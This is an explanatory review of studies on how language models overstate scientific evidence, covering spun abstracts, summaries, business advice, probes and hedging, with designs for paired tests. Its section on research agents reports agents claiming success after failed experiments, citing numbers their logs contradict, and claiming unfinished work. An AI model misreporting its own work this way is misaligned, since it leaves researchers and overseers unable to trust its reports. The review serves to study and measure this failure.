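Patients and caregivers may be a closer match for the models than clinicians are. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* reports that spin raised patients' and caregivers' ratings of treatments by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough.

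The gap of 3.38 points could come partly from errors in the neutral versions, so it does not measure the error in the spun versions alone. In one pair, the original abstract called a breast cancer drug "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the neutral version said it "was not more effective". The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the drug might have slowed progression considerably or sped it up somewhat. "The trial did not show that the drug was more effective" would fit this result, but "was not more effective" rules out a benefit that the trial left possible. A model that believed the neutral version could have rated the drug too low, which would also widen the gap.

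#### Spin in plain-language summaries

Yun and colleagues also asked each model to summarise the abstracts for a ten- or eleven-year-old. Three of the models that had been good at detecting spin then rated the treatments using only the summaries. Treatments still scored higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, by 2.47 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings, 3.59 in GPT-4o Mini's and 4.32 in OpenBioLLM 70B's. The gaps were almost the same when these models rated the treatments from the abstracts directly, so simplifying the text removed very little of the spin.

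In one pair of summaries, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B described a drug for childhood leukaemia. Its summary of the spun abstract reported that overall survival was about the same, but added that girls on the drug did better than boys and that using it "was a good thing for survival". Its summary of the neutral abstract concluded that the drug "wasn't better than the regular medicine". A parent could easily get opposite impressions from the two. However, no human readers rated the summaries, and the models that rated them were themselves susceptible to spin.

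#### Prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues tried telling the models whether an abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or the model's own earlier answer. They also asked models to look for spin and rate the treatment in a single response. In every case, they told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin. To see whether the results held outside cancer research, they repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions of these abstracts.

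| Prompt | Average gap, 30 cancer pairs | Average gap, 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Correct label supplied | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Model's own label supplied | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Detect spin and rate together | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Asking for both steps together worked best on the cancer abstracts and needed no outside label, so it would be practical for an assistant. But it worked less well on the other abstracts, where the models also detected spin less accurately (60 per cent). GPT-4o may have left some spin in its neutral versions, which would make the pairs harder to tell apart and the gaps smaller.

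A smaller gap does not always mean better judgement. With the combined prompt, AlpaCare's gap went from 6.05 to −1.29, so it rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin. For the colposcopy trial, GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun version fell from 7 to 4, but its rating of the neutral version, which contained nothing to correct, also fell from 3 to 2.

These effects may be much larger or smaller in the models people use in late 2026, but nobody appears to have published the same paired test on those models. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports newer results, but on a narrower task and for small open models of the same generation as Yun's.

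### Models as spin detectors

In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to find spin in published papers, giving it a definition of spin and a list of its categories. The model first classified Boutron's 60 abstracts four times each. It identified every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the neutral ones, for an overall accuracy of 95.8 per cent. This accuracy is far above the average in Yun's test on the same abstracts, and the more detailed instructions may have helped.

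Perlis then applied the model to 663 abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 44.6 per cent. If it made false alarms at the same rate as before, the true figure would be about 40 per cent. But the rate may have differed, because Boutron's set contained only trials with failed primary outcomes, whereas Perlis included successful trials and meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. Nobody checked the model's answers on those. According to the obstetrics review, human reviewers had earlier found spin in 56 per cent of 116 psychiatry and psychology trials, but those were different papers, so that figure can't show whether the model was right.

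In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, rather than asking about spin. They first showed the models only the abstract's conclusion, and later the whole abstract. If a model answered that a failed trial had succeeded, then changed its answer once it had the whole abstract, the conclusion had probably misled it.

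The best of the three, o1, made this mistake on 10 of the 104 failed trials. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one reported an improvement only in a subgroup, and one mixed up primary and secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, in which the conclusion clearly named the better treatment but o1 didn't know that the researchers were using it as the comparison.

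This method catches selection, and an editor can see exactly what went wrong, but it probably misses a lot. Ten out of 104 is far below the 57 per cent of heart trials in which Khan's reviewers found spin, partly because o1 often correctly identified a trial as failed even when its authors had presented the result favourably. As models get better at this, the method may flag fewer misleading conclusions.

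Ajdovec and colleagues studied another form of selection, outcome switching, in which authors report a different outcome from the one they planned. Their models had to decide whether a planned and a reported outcome matched. For example, "pain" is not a full report of "pain severity and knee range of motion". Three models voting together were right on 90 per cent of 2,496 pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right on 79 per cent. The models' F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 0.78. Older, smaller models that other researchers trained specifically for the task scored 0.87 to 0.90 on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

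### How to build a paired test in another field

Suppose a tester wants to know whether models overrate school tutoring programmes. The tester would first find randomised trials in which the primary outcome, such as maths scores, showed no clear improvement but the abstract presents the programme as a success. Two specialists should read the full papers, independently confirm this mismatch, and write down the strongest claim each trial supports.

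The tester can then prepare three versions of each abstract:

1. The original, with the names of the programme and authors removed.
2. A version with the same facts in neutral wording.
3. A version in neutral wording that also restores the missing results and gives the primary outcome its proper place.

The difference in a model's ratings between the first two versions measures the effect of wording, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of selection. Boutron's pairs change both at once. The neutral conclusion should be "the trial did not show that tutoring raised maths scores", because "tutoring did not raise maths scores" may be too strong.

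The test also needs trials in which tutoring clearly worked. One model might rate a failed programme 7 from the spun abstract and 3 from the neutral one, and rate a successful programme 8. Another might rate all three abstracts 2. The second model has a gap of 0 and so seems unaffected by spin, but it rates the successful programme no higher than the failed one. The tester can catch this by asking the specialists to rate each programme from the full paper and measuring how far the model's ratings are from theirs.

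Each version should go into a separate conversation so that the model can't compare them. The tester should ask for a summary as well as a rating, since most users would read the summary. Specialists can grade how strong the summary's claims are without knowing which abstract it came from. If a model does the grading, the tester should first compare its grades with people's grades, because Yun's three judges differed by almost two points on the average gap.

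A human comparison requires many readers. With 300 clinicians reading one abstract each, Boutron's estimate was uncertain by about 0.64 points either way, and halving that uncertainty would take roughly 1,200 clinicians. Asking each person to read several abstracts, but never two versions of the same one, would reduce the number of people needed.

The papers should be newer than the models' training data. Boutron's pairs have been available for years, so a current model's training data may include them, along with articles explaining which version contains spin.

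The test is harder to apply in fields where researchers rarely name a primary outcome in advance. In machine learning, for example, researchers may try a method on ten benchmarks and emphasise the three where it did best. The tester could treat the question in the paper's introduction as the main one, or count the results across all ten benchmarks. Either choice is open to dispute, so the specialists should choose one before they read the paper's conclusion.

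## Where language models overstate what they were given

Models can repeat an overstatement from their source, as they did with the spun abstracts. They also overstate the claims of careful sources, and how often depends on the task. Researchers have looked at three tasks: summarising a study, advising someone who has to act, and reporting on research the model did itself.

### Summaries that broaden the result

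In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Half the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Peters and Chin-Yee checked each text and summary for three kinds of broad conclusion.

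| Broad conclusion | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A general statement, with no limit on who or what it covers | Dulaglutide was "superior to placebo" over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | It is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
| Present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them |
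| Advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for heart patients | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. The next table covers only the medical abstracts, because models could add a broad conclusion to just 12 of the others. It shows how often a summary introduced a broad conclusion that the abstract lacked. The highest possible figure is 80 per cent, because 20 of the abstracts already had one.

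| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

With a plain request, Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 of the 80 abstracts it could have broadened, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14. These models rarely narrowed a broad conclusion. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception and the three Claude models never differed significantly from the abstracts.

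Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the 100 full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise research for doctors. The models' odds of including a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that the models did it 4.85 times as often. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55 per cent of the models' would. The models would probably have looked better in a comparison with press officers, who exaggerate more than *Journal Watch* authors do.

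Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made their odds of drawing a broad conclusion 1.90 times as high as with the plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The instruction may also have produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to be counted because the researchers counted any summary with at least one broad conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

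These figures measure how faithfully models kept to the source's wording, not how well their claims matched the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee counted every broadening, whether or not the evidence justified it. They counted "bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer cancers as broader than "was associated with", although few readers would act differently on the two. But they did not count it as an error when a model repeated an unjustified general claim from an abstract.

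The three categories also leave out causation. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee listed this as a change of tense. The change from association to cause probably matters more to a reader, but a summary that made the same causal claim in the past tense, with "lowered", would not have been counted. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may no longer hold.

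Newer models still add unsupported claims to summaries. For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of the registry records of 200 clinical trials, for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the record and to say so when information was missing. One person scored 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for avoiding unsupported claims was 1.55, and the next lowest was 2.29, for factual accuracy.

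Some of these claims may have been correct additions from memory, such as an explanation of how a drug works. Such additions break the instruction but don't overstate what is known. The study had only one rater and 51 summaries, so it can't show how many of the claims were harmless in this way.

Williams scored all 1,800 summaries with a program that estimates whether each sentence follows from the record. Its scores barely correlated with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.058). With so few human-scored summaries, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, but even 0.22 would be too weak for the program to replace a human reader. Williams also gave the models abstracts of related papers, which raised the program's average score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the program could not detect the most common fault, the gain is weak evidence that the models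 made fewer unsupported claims.

### Advice that leaves out the doubt

Someone who asks for advice usually wants to know what to do, and a model may answer without mentioning how weak the evidence is. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested this with six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI. In one, a consulting firm's reports took 40 per cent less time to write after the firm introduced AI tools, but the time might have fallen for other reasons, such as a simpler report format introduced in the same month.

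Each scenario had an academic version and a practical one. The academic version told the model to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships and asked whether the data showed that AI had caused the change. The practical version asked for help with a management decision. Okumura gave each version to four models, ten times each, for 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named at least one specific problem, such as confounding or reverse causation. Okumura then collected a new set of practical answers and followed each with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

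| Model | Cautious in academic version | Cautious in practical version | Cautious after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The drop is very large, but the practical setting may not have caused it. Okumura describes both versions as resting on the same statistical relationship, yet five of the six practical prompts did not state it, so a model answering them had no correlation to question. One of the five contained only the company's wish to adopt AI agents to work more efficiently and a question about where to start.

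Only the consulting scenario's practical prompt included the figure. The models answered that prompt cautiously 34 times out of 40, compared with once in 200 answers across the other five scenarios. The consulting prompt also asked "How should we judge this?", whereas the others asked for a plan or a persuasive case. Either difference could explain the caution, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

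The definition of caution is also strict. Suppose a model replies, "Reports took less time after the firm adopted AI, but your results may differ, so try it in one team first." This advice is sensible and makes no causal claim, but it would probably not count as cautious because it names no alternative explanation. An answer that lists five steps for introducing AI agents would not count either. The practical figures measure how often models volunteered a causal criticism, and the rate of overstatement could be much lower than the share of answers not counted as cautious.

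Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of the answers without seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90 per cent of them, but all 50 were Opus 4.7's practical answers. Nobody checked the scores for the academic answers or the reconsidered ones. Each percentage also comes from 60 answers, ten to each of six similar prompts in Japanese, which are much weaker evidence about other subjects than answers to 60 different prompts would be.

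The follow-up request worked, so these models can produce the right criticisms when asked. However, users who know to ask about causation are the ones who least need the warning. The request also named causal relationships, which is what the scoring rewarded. Okumura did not try a neutral request such as "please think again", so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the hint.

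The experiment does give good evidence of a narrower problem. In response to one practical prompt, about how to persuade a board that AI makes decisions more efficient, none of the 40 answers gave a specific reason for doubt. Even if the person asking didn't want one, the board would have had to decide without it.

### Research agents that misreport their own work

An agent is a model that can act as well as write, for example by running code and reading the results. When an agent reports its own experiment, it can claim much more than it achieved, even though it has the code, the logs and every result rather than just someone else's abstract.

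Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents repeatedly reported success after experiments that had clearly failed, and called the resulting work the "first ever" of its kind or a "seminal" contribution. Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to the agents evaluating results from summary files written during the experiment instead of from the raw logs, so one optimistic summary could affect every later step. The paper covers only four projects with 2025 models, and Trehan and Chopra did not count how often each failure occurred.

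For a larger test, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit, and wrote 135 papers. GPT-6 Astra then judged each paper against a list of integrity requirements, such as that every reported number must match a log. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. The most common problems were:

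- The paper did not match the code (90 papers).
- Reported numbers contradicted the evidence (85 papers).
- The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed (68 papers).

GPT-6 Astra had passing results on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and three open models, had none.

A paper failed if it broke a single requirement, and some of the errors were small. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), who re-analysed the judgements in *Beyond fabrication*, mention one paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Lee and colleagues counted misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to overstating a finding, in only 21 of the 135 papers, far below the headline figure of 114.

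The number of papers that pass also depends on which model judges them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's better results for its own company's models are probably not just bias. The share of papers that fail is much less certain than the ranking of the companies.

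An agent can check its work and still miss the problem. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient with itself. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch script. It then wrote a program to check that everything had finished, but based it on that same script, so the program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete and missed the four omitted experiments.

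#### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most false numbers in agents' papers seem to be real numbers that belong to something else, though people often describe them as invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and traced them by hand through the agents' files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the result that the paper described and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files as the result of a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 did not appear as a result at all. After adjustment for how the team had chosen the numbers, 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way.

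In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the older method had achieved, which made the new method look better than the evidence supports. In another, it reported the 1.57 seconds that a step of the program had taken as the cost of a quantum computation. That figure is wrong but not an overstatement, so the 47 errors are not all overstatements. The team did not record how many of them made the agent's work look better.

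In the team's two samples, a checker that only searched the files for each number accepted 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. To catch these errors, a checker has to establish which run produced the number and whether the sentence describes that run.

#### Explanations that the data contradict

An agent can also report every number correctly but claim more than its evidence supports about why the result occurred. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulated particle detector and asked them whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent got a result that held up in the conditions it had tested, but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or that went beyond those conditions.

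One of these agents had seemed especially careful when it rejected a false hint from Eulig that electrons produce a larger share of early light. It had measured the light and found that muons produced about twice as much of it early on. The agent then recommended using the spread of arrival times instead, and said that a muon's path spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at the nearest distance, barely more than for electrons.

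All five agents that received the false hint rejected it, but one still made this mistake, which a test that checked only whether agents rejected the hint would have missed. A structured prompt that told agents to challenge their conclusions had mixed results. None of the five Claude runs with the prompt had the problem, compared with three of five without it, but both Gemini runs with the prompt did. Eulig classified all the runs alone and presents them as proof that the failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

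Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about a condition the agent did not use as support, then checking that prediction against the data. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. Exposing the other three required a comparison with a measure already known to work, which a tester would not have for a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they need testing on new runs.

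### How to choose test tasks

No study has tested the same models on all three tasks, but there are signs that doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on another. GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity record of the nine research agents, but in Zyskind's literature-search test it badly understated what it had found.

A tester can compare settings fairly by using the same evidence in each. For the adjusted coffee cohort, the strongest allowed claim under GRADE is that heavy coffee drinking "may slightly reduce" the risk of kidney disease. The tester could build three tasks around that study:

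- **Summary:** Supply the abstract and ask for a paragraph for a health newsletter.
- **Advice:** Supply the same abstract and say that a company wants to offer free coffee to protect its employees' kidneys. Ask how to present the plan to the directors.
- **Research:** Supply the cohort's data and ask for an analysis and a short report.

The advice prompt has to contain the abstract, or the test will repeat the flaw in Okumura's experiment. The prompt should not mention causation or ask for caution, because most users won't. The tester should score the first answer, since many people will act on it without asking for a second. The test should include a persuasive request as well as a neutral one, because the wording of the question may matter as much as the task.

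The research task should include something that goes wrong. For example, the tester could delete the blood pressure readings for half of the participants. The model does well if it adjusts for blood pressure in the remaining half and reports that it adjusted only for them. If it claims to have adjusted for everyone, it has misreported its work, even if it hedges its conclusion with a phrase like "may slightly reduce". The tester needs to keep the raw logs and compare the report with them, since the model's summary may contain the same error.

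Some of the findings should justify strong wording, as in the tutoring test. The sources should also leave room for overstatement, unlike the 88 science abstracts that already contained broad conclusions. If the test is limited to 60 answers, using 60 different findings will reveal more than repeating six findings ten times, because one unusual prompt can't account for nearly all the cautious answers the way the consulting scenario did.

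The tester should report a separate score for each task. Suppose one model overstates 5 per cent of summaries and 55 per cent of advice, while another overstates 30 per cent of both. Both average 30 per cent, but a medical library that wants only summaries should choose the first.

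## Finding out whether a model registers the strength of evidence

A model that overstates a finding may lack information about how good the evidence is, or it may have that information and leave it out of its wording. The first problem calls for better sources, and the second for prompts or training that change how the model writes. The models that criticised a causal claim only when a user asked them to reconsider seem to have had the information. Such cases show only what a model can say when asked, so researchers have also looked for evidence grades inside models.

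### Probing 22 models for an evidence grade

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the text from those numbers. To build one, researchers collect the activations for many sentences that they already know have or lack the property. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for sentences with the property and low for the rest. This doesn't change the model. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property, although the model may never use it.

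Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes to predict the evidence grade of clinical claims from models' activations at the end of each claim, and separately asked the models to name the grade. The study ran in June 2026 and covered 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), some with extra medical training. Of the 45,134 claims in the collection, 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low.

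The probes had a median AUROC of 71.8. This is the chance, in per cent, that a probe scores a claim with a particular grade higher than a claim without it, averaged over the four grades. Guessing would give 50. The models' own answers were right 22.2 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and showing them eight graded examples didn't help. The 22.2 per cent figure excludes six models that gave almost every claim the same grade or ignored the required format.

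Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that doesn't appear in their answers. The probes were right about 47 per cent of the time, roughly 25 percentage points more often than the models' answers. But 48.5 per cent of the test claims had a low grade, so a program that always answered "low" would have beaten the typical probe. The probes were also trained on 14,425 graded claims, which gave them information about how common each grade was. Rank correlation with the assigned grades is a fairer comparison, and it was 0.34 for the probes' scores and −0.03 for the models' answers.

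The models may have had no way to answer correctly. About 96 per cent of the graded claims were findings from single trials, whereas GRADE users rate all the studies of an outcome together. A program had estimated each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh graded the quarter with the lowest risk moderate, the middle half low and the quarter with the highest risk very low. One claim from the highest-risk quarter was that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones. An expert who saw only that sentence couldn't tell which quarter the trial belonged to. No people attempted the task, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human score.

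### What the probes were reading

Tayebi Arasteh ran several checks on what the probes had learned, and most of the results count against the idea that the models represent evidence strength itself.

| Method of predicting the grade | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Counting words and short strings of letters, without a language model | 78.9 |
| Probe, on new claims from the same sources | 71.8 |
| Probe, within a single source | 59.9 |
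| Probe, on clinical topics it had not seen | 58.0 |
| Probe, on a grading system it had not seen | 52.0 |

A program that only counted words and letters predicted the grades better than the probes did, and adding the activations to it made its predictions worse. The wording of a claim contained clues to its grade, and the probes seem to have picked up some of them. The probes used more than length, hedges and rare words, since they beat a program based on those three features by 11.3 points. But once Tayebi Arasteh accounted for the word-counting program's predictions, the probes' remaining correlation with the grades was 0.11 and wasn't statistically significant in any model.

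The transfer tests support the same conclusion. The claims were graded under three systems, and probes trained on two of them did little better than chance on the third. Scores on new topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease, and were highest for topics whose claims all came from one source. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best probe result of any model, at 75.7. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' activations stay closer to the words themselves, which would explain this result. It would be odd if the probes were measuring medical knowledge.

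The claims about overturned medical practices probably made the probes look better than they were. These 395 claims concern treatments and policies that were standard until a randomised trial contradicted them, and they make up 77 per cent of the high-grade claims. Tayebi Arasteh labelled them as strongly supported but false, to separate evidence from truth. One describes a trial of lockable pesticide storage boxes, which the World Health Organization had recommended to prevent poisonings in farming areas. The trial found no benefit, and the text ends by calling the result a reversal, so a true report is labelled false. These claims are also typically 130 words long, compared with 22 for the single-trial findings. A probe could identify most of the high-grade claims from their length or from the word "reversal".

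The same practices could be used for a much better test. If a model finished training before a practice was reversed, its activations should show strong support for the practice, but the activations of a model trained after the reversal should not. Tayebi Arasteh describes a similar test but reports no result from it.

Another claim in the study is that models represent evidence strength separately from truth. In a set of claims where the two were unrelated, the probe for grades predicted truth no better than chance. However, nearly all the low-grade claims in that set came from a different source than the high-grade ones, and the probe separated the two grades almost perfectly. It may have been detecting the source, which would carry no information about truth.

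The study shows only that the activations retain vocabulary that tends to go with certain grades in this collection. It leaves open whether models also judge how strong the evidence is. A more complex probe might find such a judgement, and Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or a little fine-tuning might improve the stated grades. A stricter test would use pairs of claims in nearly identical words, such as "statins prevent heart attacks" and "garlic prevents heart attacks", and try the probe on topics absent from its training data.

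Results differ when a model is given the study itself. In an earlier comparison, Gemini models and GPT-5 rated the evidence in cancer papers much as experts did. A tester can diagnose a particular model by giving it the same paper in two separate conversations, asking for an evidence grade in one and a summary in the other. If the grade matches the experts' but the summary is too strong, the fault is in the writing. If the grade is also too high, changing the model's style won't be enough.

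### Whether each hedge has a stable meaning

Even a model that can judge evidence needs to use hedges consistently. Readers could learn that a model writes "perhaps" when it is 80 per cent confident, if it always does so. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing that hedge, then checked how well the average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

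On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned what its "probably" meant in one subject would often misread it in another. Several models were also more confident when they used the same hedge on question sets where they were more accurate, which suggests that the hedge's meaning shifts with the difficulty of the subject.

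The low errors are less impressive than they look because each model's hedges had similar averages. If a model is about 90 per cent confident in nearly every sentence, 0.9 will be a good prediction whichever hedge it uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its hedges were among the hardest to tell apart.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across subjects, but much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the options. When they removed it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether these models hedge at all is some indication of their confidence, but their choice between "may" and "probably" is a much weaker one. Matching wording to four grades of evidence depends on that choice.

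### Putting known numbers into words

Confidence estimates are uncertain, so it helps to test wording where the right answer is known. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a list of 100 risk estimates for an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Models were scored from 0 to 1, mainly on whether they used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused.

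GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. The likelihood phrases it chose were also close to the meanings experts give them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. It scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Giving them the exact summary figures, so they had nothing to calculate, didn't improve either score. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in turning numbers into words.

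That conclusion is convincing for the weaker models' likelihood scores, but the certainty test was probably too hard. The estimates were always fairly close together. For an event with a risk of about 45 per cent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far estimates typically lie from their average, ranged from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points. A sensible person might call all these predictions "somewhat certain" or "highly certain" and never use "completely uncertain". Each prompt also showed only one prediction, so a model couldn't compare it with the others. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead of their original measure, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

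The difference between the two tasks still matters for evidence, because a reader needs to know whether a risk of 30 per cent comes from one small study or from twenty large ones. GPT-5.4 was good at expressing the size of the risk but not at expressing how firmly the estimates supported it, and an evidence grade describes something closer to the second.

### A direction that controls hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that they could make a model hedge more or less by changing its activations in one direction. They collected questions that a model had answered with a lot of hedging and questions that it had answered plainly. In each layer they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *r*, is a direction in the space of activations, and they could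 add any amount of it while the model was writing:

new activations = old activations + α × *r*

A positive α made the answers more hedged and a negative α made them plainer. This worked in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

How much a model hedged correlated only weakly with how much its answers varied in meaning when the researchers asked again, averaging about 0.3 across the three models. Ji and colleagues therefore added more of the hedging direction where a model's answers varied a lot but its wording was plain. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident false answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent of the total. About two-thirds of that drop came from answers the model now declined to give, and the rest from false answers it now hedged. Correct answers also fell, from 48.5 to 46.4 per cent.

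Some of the benefit may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. On one question set, a random direction reduced confident false answers from 40.2 to 35.2 per cent, while the hedging direction reduced them to 26.2 per cent. All the answers were short, so the method might behave differently in a summary where only some claims need a hedge.

When Tayebi Arasteh applied the same technique to the direction for evidence grades, the models' stated certainty changed no more than it did with random directions. Researchers can therefore adjust how much a model hedges, but they have not found a signal for evidence strength that could control the hedging. A model's own confidence would be an imperfect substitute. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes of Gemma 3 27B predicted the confidence the model would state much better than they predicted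 whether its answer was right.

### How training could produce overconfident wording

Researchers often blame overconfident wording on reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after this training. The earlier versions used more weakening phrases, such as "I think", than strengthening ones, such as "I'm certain", and the later versions did the opposite. This reversal makes it less likely that the models simply copied overconfidence from human writing.

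There is only weak evidence for the common explanation that people prefer assertive answers. In four datasets of human choices between texts, weakening phrases appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72 per cent. People seem to have had a small bias against hedges and none in favour of strengthening phrases such as "I'm certain". The bias against hedges is only a correlation, because the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

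The scores in this kind of training usually come from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would choose. The reward model can exaggerate a small human preference. When *Relying on the Unreliable* tested one trained on these datasets, plain openings to an answer scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Readers in the same study, however, relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

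Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached high or low confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. Reward models favoured the versions with high scores, even when the answer was bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Language models trained with it had lower calibration error than those trained with the ordinary one. This is better evidence that reward models affect calibration than a comparison of models before and after training, because the researchers changed the reward model itself.

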